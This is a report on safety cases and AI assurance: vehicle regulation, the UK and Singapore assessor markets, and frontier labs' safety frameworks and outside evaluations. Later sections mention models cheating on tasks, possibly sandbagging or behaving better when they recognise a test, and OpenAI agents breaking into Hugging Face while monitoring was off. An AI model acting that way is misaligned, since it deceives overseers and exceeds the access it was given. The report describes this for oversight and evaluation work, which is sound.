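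The best way to test a safety case is to check its predictions after release. If a taxi company claims that its cars will enter a closed construction zone less than once in ten million miles, and it happens three times in a week, the claim is wrong, however good the argument for it looked. Waymo monitors its cars for this purpose, and a problem in the field can lead to a suspension. But people on the road bear the risk while the company collects the data. Staged releases limit that risk, and a regulator that knows the predicted rates in advance can hold the company to them.

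### Where the law requires a safety case

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules adopted the first ones for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must show that a system poses no unreasonable risk, using a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The forum produced two texts because countries belong to different agreements. One, UN Regulation 185, covers the approval of cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The other is a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists its main requirements: tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a documented safety case, and monitoring and reporting after release. A draft of that regulation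 set no single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

The forum's vote has different legal effects in different countries. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US all supported the rules, and gives late July as the expected date for them to take effect. Regulation 185 binds only the countries that apply it, which can include Japan, the UK and EU members. The US does not apply UN Regulations, and the Global Technical Regulation binds American companies only once federal regulators write it into their own rules.

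The two routes also differ in who judges the safety case. Under Regulation 185, a government approval authority must accept the vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and in 2021 Waymo proposed that the US begin regulating driverless cars in the same way, with each manufacturer certifying its own safety case.

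## United Kingdom and Singapore: building a market for outside assessors

Most companies in the UK and Singapore that let an outsider check their AI do so by choice. A carmaker may soon need a safety case to sell a driverless car in Britain, but a British bank or a Singaporean hospital can usually decide whether to hire an assessor. Both governments want more organisations to hire assessors and are trying to build an industry of competent ones. The UK started with the assessors' qualifications, while Singapore started by matching companies with testers and publishing what they learned.

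### Counting the UK market

In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government estimated that 524 firms sold AI assurance in the UK and that they contributed £1.01 billion in gross value added in 2024. Gross value added is the value of what firms produce minus the goods and services they buy to produce it, which is roughly their wages and profits.

Most of these firms are not independent assessors. DSIT gave a breakdown in 2024, when it first published the total:

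| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms, for which assurance is one business among several | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| Companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house | 33 |

Companies that build AI themselves are therefore the largest group of suppliers. The 84 specialists contribute £0.36 billion of the total. An earlier government study found only 17 specialists in 2023, but the two studies may have searched differently, so it is hard to say how much of the increase is real. Elsewhere the roadmap gives a figure of 161 UK-based assurance firms without explaining how it relates to the 524.

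Official statistics have no separate category for AI assurance, so researchers have to find the firms and estimate how much of their work counts. The consultancy Frontier Economics did this for DSIT. Two similar studies show how such estimates can be made. For Frontier Economics' *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*, researchers searched descriptions that more than 2 million British businesses give of their services. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence sector study methodological annex* describes estimating each firm's AI staff from surveys and web data, then applying a figure for value added per worker.

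If the assurance estimate relied on similar steps, it is sensitive to small judgments. DSIT's estimate works out at about £80,000 of value added for each of the 12,572 employees in its total. If one of the 524 firms were a consultancy with 1,000 staff and a web page about responsible AI, counting 50 of its staff as assurance workers instead of 5 would raise total value added by £3.6 million.

The forecasts are shakier. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at about the rate of the previous five years. The roadmap raised this to £18.8 billion, on condition that the country removes barriers to the adoption of AI, but did not show the calculation. The yearly growth each figure needs is easy to work out:

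(6.53 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 18%

(18.8 ÷ 1.01)^(1/11) − 1 ≈ 30%

AI assurance would have to grow by 30% a year for eleven years, which few industries do, and become almost five times as large as the UK's cyber security assurance market is now. DSIT calls that market mature and values it at nearly £4 billion.

People repeat these numbers without much care. One announcement from June 2026 contains both the £18.8 billion forecast and a quotation about six-fold growth, which comes from the older forecast. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the larger figure an earlier date, 2030. The safest conclusion is that the UK has a small AI assurance industry whose future size is unknown.

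### Why companies do not buy more

The UK government names four barriers: quality, skills, access to information and innovation.

A company that wants its hiring tool checked has trouble telling a good assessor from a bad one. When the roadmap came out, some certificates for AI assurance skills existed, but none were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation. The government also cites the World Privacy Forum, a research group, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed contained faulty measures that could lead to harm. That figure includes tools that only mention such a measure, so the share that would mislead a user is probably lower.

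Good assessors are also scarce. Someone who audits a hiring tool needs to understand statistics, discrimination law and how recruiters work. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurance firms mostly train their own auditors, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use. Newcomers have no clear way into the work.

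Some companies withhold information that an assessor needs, while others hand over too much and expose personal data. One technical remedy is a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where an assessor can test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential information. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has piloted enclaves with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

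Weak incentives are part of the barrier to innovation. A firm that spends a year inventing a better test for chatbots pays the whole cost, while its competitors can copy the idea. Frontier Economics lists such spillovers among the reasons the market is smaller than it could be.

Many companies may not want a thorough examination of their AI. DSIT found that most buyers of assurance want to protect their reputation. Only 44% of the business leaders it surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing rules. This may not indicate strong demand for assurance, because one of the main reasons for discomfort was limited understanding of what assurance involves.

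### Vetting people, methods or firms

The government considered three ways to show customers which assessors are any good.

| What the scheme vets | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| People, through a professional certificate or register | An assessor who lacks training or breaks a code of ethics | A qualified assessor who gives in to an employer eager to keep a client |
| Methods, such as a procedure for bias audits | A test that can't measure what it is supposed to measure | A sound test that somebody runs on the wrong data |
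| Firms, through accreditation | Poor supervision, conflicts of interest, untrained staff | A bad judgment by a firm that followed all its procedures |

In New York, one bias audit used invented applicants with randomly generated scores. A certified method for bias audits would have ruled that out. A professional register could have struck off the auditor afterwards if someone had noticed and complained. An accreditation body might have caught the problem if it had happened to review that audit.

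The government thought it was too early to certify methods, even though the idea looks attractive. The technical standards are new, and a certificate could suggest that experts agree on a method when they don't. Assessors often combine several methods to suit a client, which makes it hard to decide what to certify. Certification can also be slow. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for the security of computer products, it takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have stayed out because of the cost. Once a test is certified, a firm may hesitate to improve it.

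Efforts to accredit firms ran into a similar problem. UKAS can accredit companies that certify others to ISO/IEC 42001, but few standards exist for accrediting the rest of the market. One set of requirements would have to fit firms that do very different work, from attacking chatbots to reviewing company policies.

The government chose to start with the qualifications of individual assessors. Certification would show that an assessor has learned the subject, while registration would mean that a professional authority has judged their existing skills and experience against a standard. BCS, the professional body for IT, had already called for a register, and the UK Cyber Security Council offered a model. A code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills can also be written before the technical standards are finished.

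This seems a sensible first step but weaker as protection for the public. Defining what a competent bias auditor must be able to do requires agreement on what a good bias audit is, and that agreement is still missing. A voluntary register has less power than a medical one, because an assessor who is struck off can keep working. BCS also has an interest in the outcome. It said the roadmap reflected long-standing recommendations from its members, and it now leads the body designing the profession.

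Cavanaugh and Camilleri would focus more on firms. They want the AI Security Institute to help set requirements for assessors of AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS to vet firms against them. Government buyers would then have a list of approved suppliers. The plan would create customers for assessors, whereas a register only makes assessors easier to compare. New firms would not have to build their own testing software, because the institute already publishes Inspect, a free tool that several other countries' safety institutes use. The plan would need a political decision to widen the institute's remit, which now centres on security research.

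### The consortium and the fund

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the UK government launched the consortium that is supposed to build the profession. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the founding members are BCS, UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts. The trade association techUK leads a separate group that represents industry.

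The consortium has an initial term of one year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in that time:

- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering assessors
- a framework of the skills they need
- requirements for the information that clients should give them
- recommendations on data standards and on recognition abroad
- recommendations on how the profession should develop

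AI auditing will probably be the first specialism with its own certificate, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). The code, the skills framework and the work on information were all still under way in late September, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). A British company looking for an assessor that autumn had no more basis for choosing one than it had a year earlier.

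The AI Assurance Innovation Fund was supposed to spend £11 million on new ways to assess highly capable AI, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January the government announced £10.5 million for a Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, the UK's national measurement standards laboratory (Horton, 2026, *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*). ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If all £10.5 million comes from the fund, £0.5 million remains for other recipients.

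DSIT awarded NPL the contract without a competition, saying that for technical reasons it had no reasonable alternative. The contract is expected to run from April 2026 to March 2030. NPL is a plausible choice, since assessors can't compare results until they measure the same thing in the same way. But a four-year research programme at one laboratory is different from a fund that assurance firms can apply to. In September techUK was still discussing what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". In November *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026) described the roadmap's delivery as well under way and cited the consortium and the centre, but no grants.

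### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the digital industry, launched AI Verify in 2022 as a testing framework with free software. Companies use it for first-party checks, in which they test their own AI against eleven principles, such as fairness and transparency. According to Digital Watch's *Singapore opens global sandbox to test AI responsibly*, the principles correspond to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

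In February 2025 IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, started the Global AI Assurance Pilot to bring in outside testers. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to use a large language model or a similar model that also handles images or sound, and had to be in use or intended for use. The tester had to come from a different organisation and examine how the application behaved rather than the company's procedures.

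Testers also had to examine the whole application. If a hospital connected a well-tested language model to outdated records, a test of the model alone would not reveal the mistake.

Of the 17 applications, 12 were for the organisation's own staff and five for outside users. A person was involved in checking or using the output in 12 of the 17. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and did jobs such as summarising documents, translating and writing code. Most participants cared about accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their use, and offensive or dangerous content.

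### How such a test works

The two examples below are hypothetical, but they use methods that the pilot's participants used or recommended.

A hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records for doctors. The hospital and the tester first agree on the errors that matter, which are missing allergies and invented diagnoses. Testing for insulting language would be a waste of time. No ready-made test data is suitable, so they prepare 2,000 realistic records, including some in which two doctors' notes contradict each other.

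Doctors don't have time to read 2,000 summaries, so the tester has another language model judge them. The judge also makes mistakes, which the tester must measure by comparing its verdicts with the doctors' on a smaller sample. If 4% of summaries are bad, a sample of 200 will contain only about eight bad ones, too few to show how often the judge misses them. The tester therefore adds summaries with deliberate errors.

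Suppose the judge catches 90% of bad summaries and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. The share it rejects is

0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.084

so the summariser looks twice as bad as it is. Because the tester has measured the judge's errors, it can correct the result:

(0.084 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04

Without the doctors' sample, the hospital would not know whether to believe 8.4%, or even whether the real figure was higher or lower.

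An insurer's chatbot answers customers' questions about what their policies cover. It searches the policy documents for the right clause and gives it to a language model, which writes the answer. The tester writes 1,000 questions based on real policies and finds that 855 answers are correct.

The insurer can't tell from that result what to fix, so the tester also examines the clauses the search returned. The search found the wrong clause 100 times, and all of those answers were wrong. Another 45 answers were wrong because the model misread the right clause. The insurer should therefore improve the search first, because a better language model could remove fewer than a third of the errors. Since the public can use this chatbot, the tester also runs standard tests for harmful content and tries to trick it into promising a payment that the policy excludes.

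The AI Verify Foundation reported that standard benchmarks were of little use in the pilot, except for testing harmful content. Its four recommendations are to test what matters for the particular use, expect to create test data, look inside the application as well as at its output, and use language models as judges only with care. Participants relied on human experts at every stage. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* quotes the foundation's Shameek Kundu as saying, "The technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust".

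These lessons are useful and mostly unsurprising. The pilot had 17 volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't show that outside testing makes applications safer, or that outsiders find more faults than a company's own engineers would. Participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a way to accredit testers. Singapore tried out the tests before considering who is competent to run them, while the UK is describing competent assessors first. An advantage of Singapore's order is that an accreditor will have real tests to learn from.

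### The sandbox

IMDA and the foundation turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. According to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), the programme is open to organisations that build or use generative AI and to testing firms that want to try out their methods or find customers. A test lasts up to three months and ends with a published case study or report. Each application must also let the organisers learn something new, so a customer-service chatbot might be rejected if several similar ones have already been tested.

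The tests can cover risks such as false statements, data leaks, harm to health and a lack of human oversight. A company that takes part gets test results and some publicity, but no certificate. Unlike many schemes called sandboxes, this one provides neither a software environment nor a regulator's approval.

Singapore's programme publishes its reports, whereas in most private assurance only the client sees them. Other companies can therefore copy a good test, which eases the incentive problem that holds back innovation in the UK. But the participants are volunteers, and a testing firm that joined to find customers has reason to soften any public criticism of its first customer.

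### A prototype of the full process

The pilot dealt only with technical tests. Kim and colleagues, who released their prototype in January 2026, tried to design a process that covers an AI system from the first idea to its use. They set five requirements for it:

1. It should examine both how people built the system and how well the system works.
2. It should cover every stage and everyone involved, including the people the system affects.
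3. It should give assessors clear instructions.
4. It should lead to specific recommendations.
5. There should be evidence that it is usable and effective.

The prototype has four parts, including a responsibility matrix that shows who should do what at each stage and an interview guide that gives the assessor questions for each person. Another part, the maturity matrix, rates the work on many points from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate ratings for process and results. For example, one row covers whether a system fits the way an organisation works. A team that never considered how staff do the job today is rated "lagging" on process.

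The last part is a report template with four possible overall grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system. The others mean the system falls below basic expectations, meets them, or meets the best current practice. Grading a lack of access separately from a poor result is a good idea, because a client can't pass by withholding information.

The researchers tried the process on two systems. One was a tool meant to label business documents at a large private company. They interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the project because they wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it would work. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users. One designer described "building something that no one was asking for", and the company never deployed the tool.

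The other system, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed seven people. One intended user wanted to know what effect the model had on people in need of housing, but had no way to find out. Three successive teams had worked on the system, so some knowledge of the early decisions had been lost.

A test of accuracy alone would have missed most of these serious problems. They also support the researchers' advice that a company with money for only one assessment should have it before building anything.

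The evidence for the process as a whole is thin. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance figures or documents, so they tested the interviews but not the half of the process used to judge results. On their own scale, they might have had to give both systems the lowest grade. They interviewed nobody who needed housing. They also applied the matrix to the first system after using that system to help design it, so a good fit is weaker evidence.

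Six experts from finance, carmaking and a non-profit then heard a ten-minute presentation and gave their opinions. Most found the process sound and easy to learn, though none had used it. Some expected different assessors to reach different judgments. One of them thought the errors could be "quite severe" and that the process suited general-purpose AI less well. Another expert found it too general. The researchers had recruited the experts through their own contacts and referrals. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, sponsors the research centre that funded the work.

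Kim and colleagues acknowledge that showing whether the process improves AI systems would require a long randomised study comparing teams that use it with teams that don't. Recruiting those teams might be hard. One expert, a lawyer at a car company, could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to an outside assessment by choice, because internal staff know the business and the system better.

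### When the assessed company pays

Supporters of a market expect competition to improve assurance. Assessors who find real problems should gain a good reputation and more clients, and their fees pay for better tests and staff. Kim and colleagues favour outside assessors because a company's own staff have a conflict of interest. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups also said they would not trust assurance that came only from a developer with profits to make.

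A market for assessors works well when the customer wants to find the faults. A hospital buying software to read X-rays loses a lot if the software misses tumours, so it has reason to choose a strict assessor. The vendor, however, needs a clean report to show to hospitals. If one assessor passes 95% of products and another passes 75% at the same price, the vendor will be tempted to choose the first, and few hospitals will know the difference. DSIT found that most buyers of assurance want to protect their reputation, which suggests that many of them are closer to the vendor's position than to the hospital's.

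No one seems to have measured how lenient paid AI assessors are. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, run by economists including Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone. Factories there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The researchers found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

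The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect was due to payment alone. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than fairness or reliability. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that an independent audit can be of little use when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor, and that better rules can fix this while keeping the market.

Under all three ways of vetting assessors, the client still pays the assessor. A code of ethics can forbid an assessor to soften a finding, and accreditation can require a firm to manage conflicts of interest, but the client can still hire a different assessor next year. Insurers and investors may help. According to techUK, they increasingly ask for evidence of assurance, and they lose money if a lenient assessor misses a costly fault. Insurers have less reason to care about faults that never lead to claims,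 such as those in a hiring tool that rejects people who never find out why.

Publishing the reports, as Kim and colleagues suggest, would also help, because readers could notice a firm that never finds anything wrong. Repeat tests would help too if NPL's centre can develop measurements that give the same result whoever carries them out. An outsider could then retest a random sample of systems and identify assessors whose results are always too favourable. The roadmap's four actions include neither such retests nor a different way of paying assessors.

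## Frontier AI companies: their own safety frameworks and outside evaluators

A frontier safety framework is a company's own set of rules for deciding when an AI model has become too dangerous to release or develop further. The company also runs most of the tests and makes the decision, while outside evaluators check parts of the work. Some evaluators refuse payment, which removes the conflict of interest a fee would create, but they still depend on the company because it decides what they can see.

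Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, 11 other companies have similar frameworks, and laws in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

### What a framework contains

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous capability. For each, it describes how a model could contribute to severe harm and sets two thresholds. It defines severe harm as harm that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

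| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives people with basic training real help in creating a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole job without people |
| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the search for useful flaws | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people |
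| AI self-improvement | It is worth as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | It outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 |

If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that is good at hacking, these include measures against misuse, security against theft and, before large-scale use inside the company, protection against the model misbehaving. At the Critical level, the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing the model. In 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards this level would need, so its rule was to halt development until it had done so.

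OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends what safeguards a model needs. Top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

Unlike China's 90% pass mark, none of these thresholds is a fixed number that a tester can check a result against. Even the most quantitative ones depend on an estimated baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one of its thresholds for automated AI research at a doubling of the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

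Anthropic would count its threshold as crossed if AI tripled the pace of progress, while OpenAI's measure of speed requires a fivefold increase. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

### How the companies' rules differ

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the models the company has released and the most worrying of those it uses only internally, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

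| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal challenge | Staff look for weaknesses in the draft report, and at least 200 employees see the final text without redactions | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the threats and recommends safeguards |
| Decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Top management, overseen by a board committee |
| Outside review | Compulsory in a few cases, plus a yearly check on procedure | Advice from outside experts where OpenAI thinks it appropriate |
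| Changes to the rules | The board approves them and Anthropic publishes them by the day they take effect | OpenAI announced a rewrite in August 2026 |

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board and has no financial stake in the company, can also demand a review. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

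These are good rules on independence, but the reviews come late. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board. By then the chief executive has normally approved it, and reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Their criticism can embarrass the company or influence its next decision, but it will often come too late to affect the decision under review. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished earlier in future.

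The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels" and early-warning tests that should flag a model before it reaches one. Company councils then review the argument that a release is safe. Google DeepMind, too, decides for itself when to involve outsiders. It treats its stricter security levels as recommendations for the whole industry because it argues that one company's precautions do little good if others take none.

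Anthropic now reasons in a similar way. It originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, according to GovAI. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and separated what it would do alone from what it thinks everyone should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do useful safety research.

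This could well be true, but any company could make the same argument at any time. Anthropic has limited its own use of it somewhat. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. The company also promises to delay a highly capable model if it clearly has the lead, or if all its competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. It admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether either condition is met. OpenAI has made a similar exception for itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

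OpenAI's rule for Critical models got its first real test in August 2026, when the company found that its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused some training and announced that month that it was rewriting the framework because the text, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited its systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) also describes new monitoring that samples everything the most capable models write during training and requires about 20% extra computing. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the threshold, and it set out stronger safeguards for the model's release.

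The pause and the monitoring were real burdens, so the framework did influence what OpenAI did. But when a company rewrites a rule just as it starts to apply, outsiders have trouble telling whether it is correcting the rule or avoiding it. Anthropic's yearly outside check would not settle this either, because it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the new rules are weaker than the old ones. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, most of them with small changes.

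### Testing a model before release

The first check is the company's own tests. Their results depend heavily on how hard the testers try, a problem that evaluators call elicitation. Suppose a model completes a difficult hacking task on 20% of its attempts. If the testers give it one attempt, it will probably fail. If they give it ten and keep the best, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

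An attacker can usually try ten times, so the second figure is the relevant one. Anthropic (2026) lists lapses it found in its first year under the policy. These included tests that left out basic techniques of this kind and another set of tests that finished three days late. The company judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, and responded partly by making the rules more flexible.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out this capability was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

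Outsiders also test some models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that its model o3 had been tested by the American and British government institutes and three independent labs. The labs were METR (which studies what AI can do without supervision), Apollo Research (which looks for models that deceive their developers) and Pattern Labs. The testers received early versions as well as the candidates for release. OpenAI also arranged outside tests of GPT-5 that covered deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things.

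These tests can reveal things that scores alone would not. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI read the model's written reasoning, which helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and exposed many cases of cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about matters METR could not examine itself. The answers made METR more confident in its results, but that added confidence depends on OpenAI having answered accurately.

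Companies can also influence what evaluators publish. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and let OpenAI read its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper. METR had used that draft to discuss how OpenAI responded to METR's advice to state clear criteria for the thresholds. METR disclosed the request and said the change did not affect its conclusions.

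The company publishes a system card at release, which describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. OpenAI includes outsiders' findings "where possible and relevant", so it chooses which findings appear. Graders who compare companies also rely mostly on public documents and companies' own answers. In its July 2025 index, the institute that surveyed OpenAI gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than today's. These grades are a fair measure of what companies disclose and promise, but a weaker measure of whether they keep their promises.

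Even a thorough outside test of the finished model may come long after the company has begun using it internally, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out. The paper adds that much of the danger depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

### An audit team inside the company

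A board overseeing these decisions needs information from someone other than the managers who made them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent internal audit team, like those at banks and listed companies. The team would be separate from those that build models and safeguards, and would report directly to the board. The paper describes three things it could audit.

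| Subject | A question for the auditors | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Do its filters stop dangerous answers when people attack them? | Quickly | High |
| The systems around it | Would anyone notice if somebody stole or misused the model? | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Did the right people approve the release, with the right information? | Slowest | Low |

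The cheapest audit, which checks only a company's written procedures, is also the easiest to pass. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had documented its risks and incident procedures but failed to fix a known software flaw, which hackers exploited in 2017. An auditor who read only the procedures would have missed this failure. The researchers therefore favour combining all three levels of audit, although this costs the most.

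Staffing involves a similar compromise. A company's own employees know its systems and can see secrets without those secrets leaving the company, but outsiders may suspect them of leniency. An outside firm looks more independent and can start quickly, but it knows the company less well and may hope to sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mix, with a chief audit executive inside the company who plans the work and brings in specialists. The executive can then keep the most sensitive evidence, but the specialists have to trust the executive's account of it.

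The usual yearly audit looks slow given the pace of AI development. By one estimate, major models come out about every 110 days, so about three are released between audits. Even a quick review takes six to eight weeks, roughly half the time between releases, and gives only limited assurance. Software could check records such as access logs continuously, but someone would have to audit the software. More frequent audits also take up time that safety staff might otherwise spend fixing problems.

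The case for an internal audit team rests on experience in other industries, because the researchers have no results from a frontier AI company. But a dispute about OpenAI shows what a board might want one to investigate. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, the previous month. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. An internal auditor could find out who still does that team's work and whether they have the authority to do it, though the public would probably not see the findings.

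### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

Companies that sign this chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate such a model in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than a similar one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody suitable. In the second case they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. That exception is understandable while there are so few evaluators, but a company's search may also fail because it offers poor terms.

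The code also requires companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board, or an equivalent body, that the company manages the most serious risks properly. Gomez and colleagues note that it leaves open who does this and how. An internal audit team would be enough, so the code does not require a company to hire an outside auditor to check its risk management.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta has the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that it meets them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the code and California's law, and said its own framework went beyond both.

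The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties for only four months, since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The Commission can also impose fines, up to the same maximum as for large providers of high-risk systems. No other body in this field can require access to a model in all EU countries.

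### What each level of access allows an assessor to conclude

The conclusions an assessor can reach depend on what the company lets them see. The table combines the kinds of information that Gomez and colleagues distinguish with the kinds of access evaluators have had.

| Access | What the assessor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | That a failure exists, if the assessor finds it | Whether there are others, and what the model can do without filters |
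| Early or unfiltered versions, with their written reasoning | Roughly what the model is capable of, and whether it seems to hide its abilities | Whether the company uses the model safely |
| Policies and descriptions of test methods | Whether the rules and tests are well designed | Whether staff follow them |
| Staff, incident records and internal messages | Whether the rules work in practice | How the model behaves in cases that nobody recorded |
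| The model's internals, training data and logs | Whether technical evidence supports the company's claims | Whether the assessor has understood it correctly |

Testing through the public interface is much better at proving that a model has a fault than that it doesn't. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, an assessor who holds 1,000 of them has only a

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

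chance of seeing it happen. With millions of users, it would happen every day. An assessor with access to the company's own logs could search for such answers directly.

Giving assessors more access also creates more risk. Someone who steals a model's internals can run it without any safeguards, and a description of the filters helps people get around them. Companies can reduce these risks by having assessors work on site, on monitored machines, for a limited time. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some secrets to only part of an audit team, or having an AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share.

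Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels that reflect these differences. At the first level, an auditor relies mainly on information from the company and can draw conclusions about a particular system. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, takes fewer statements on trust and examines risks across the whole company. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They also want auditors to set their own criteria, and propose a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

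### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the unreleased model responsible because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI let METR investigate. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reprints the opening of the report. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they worked without payment.

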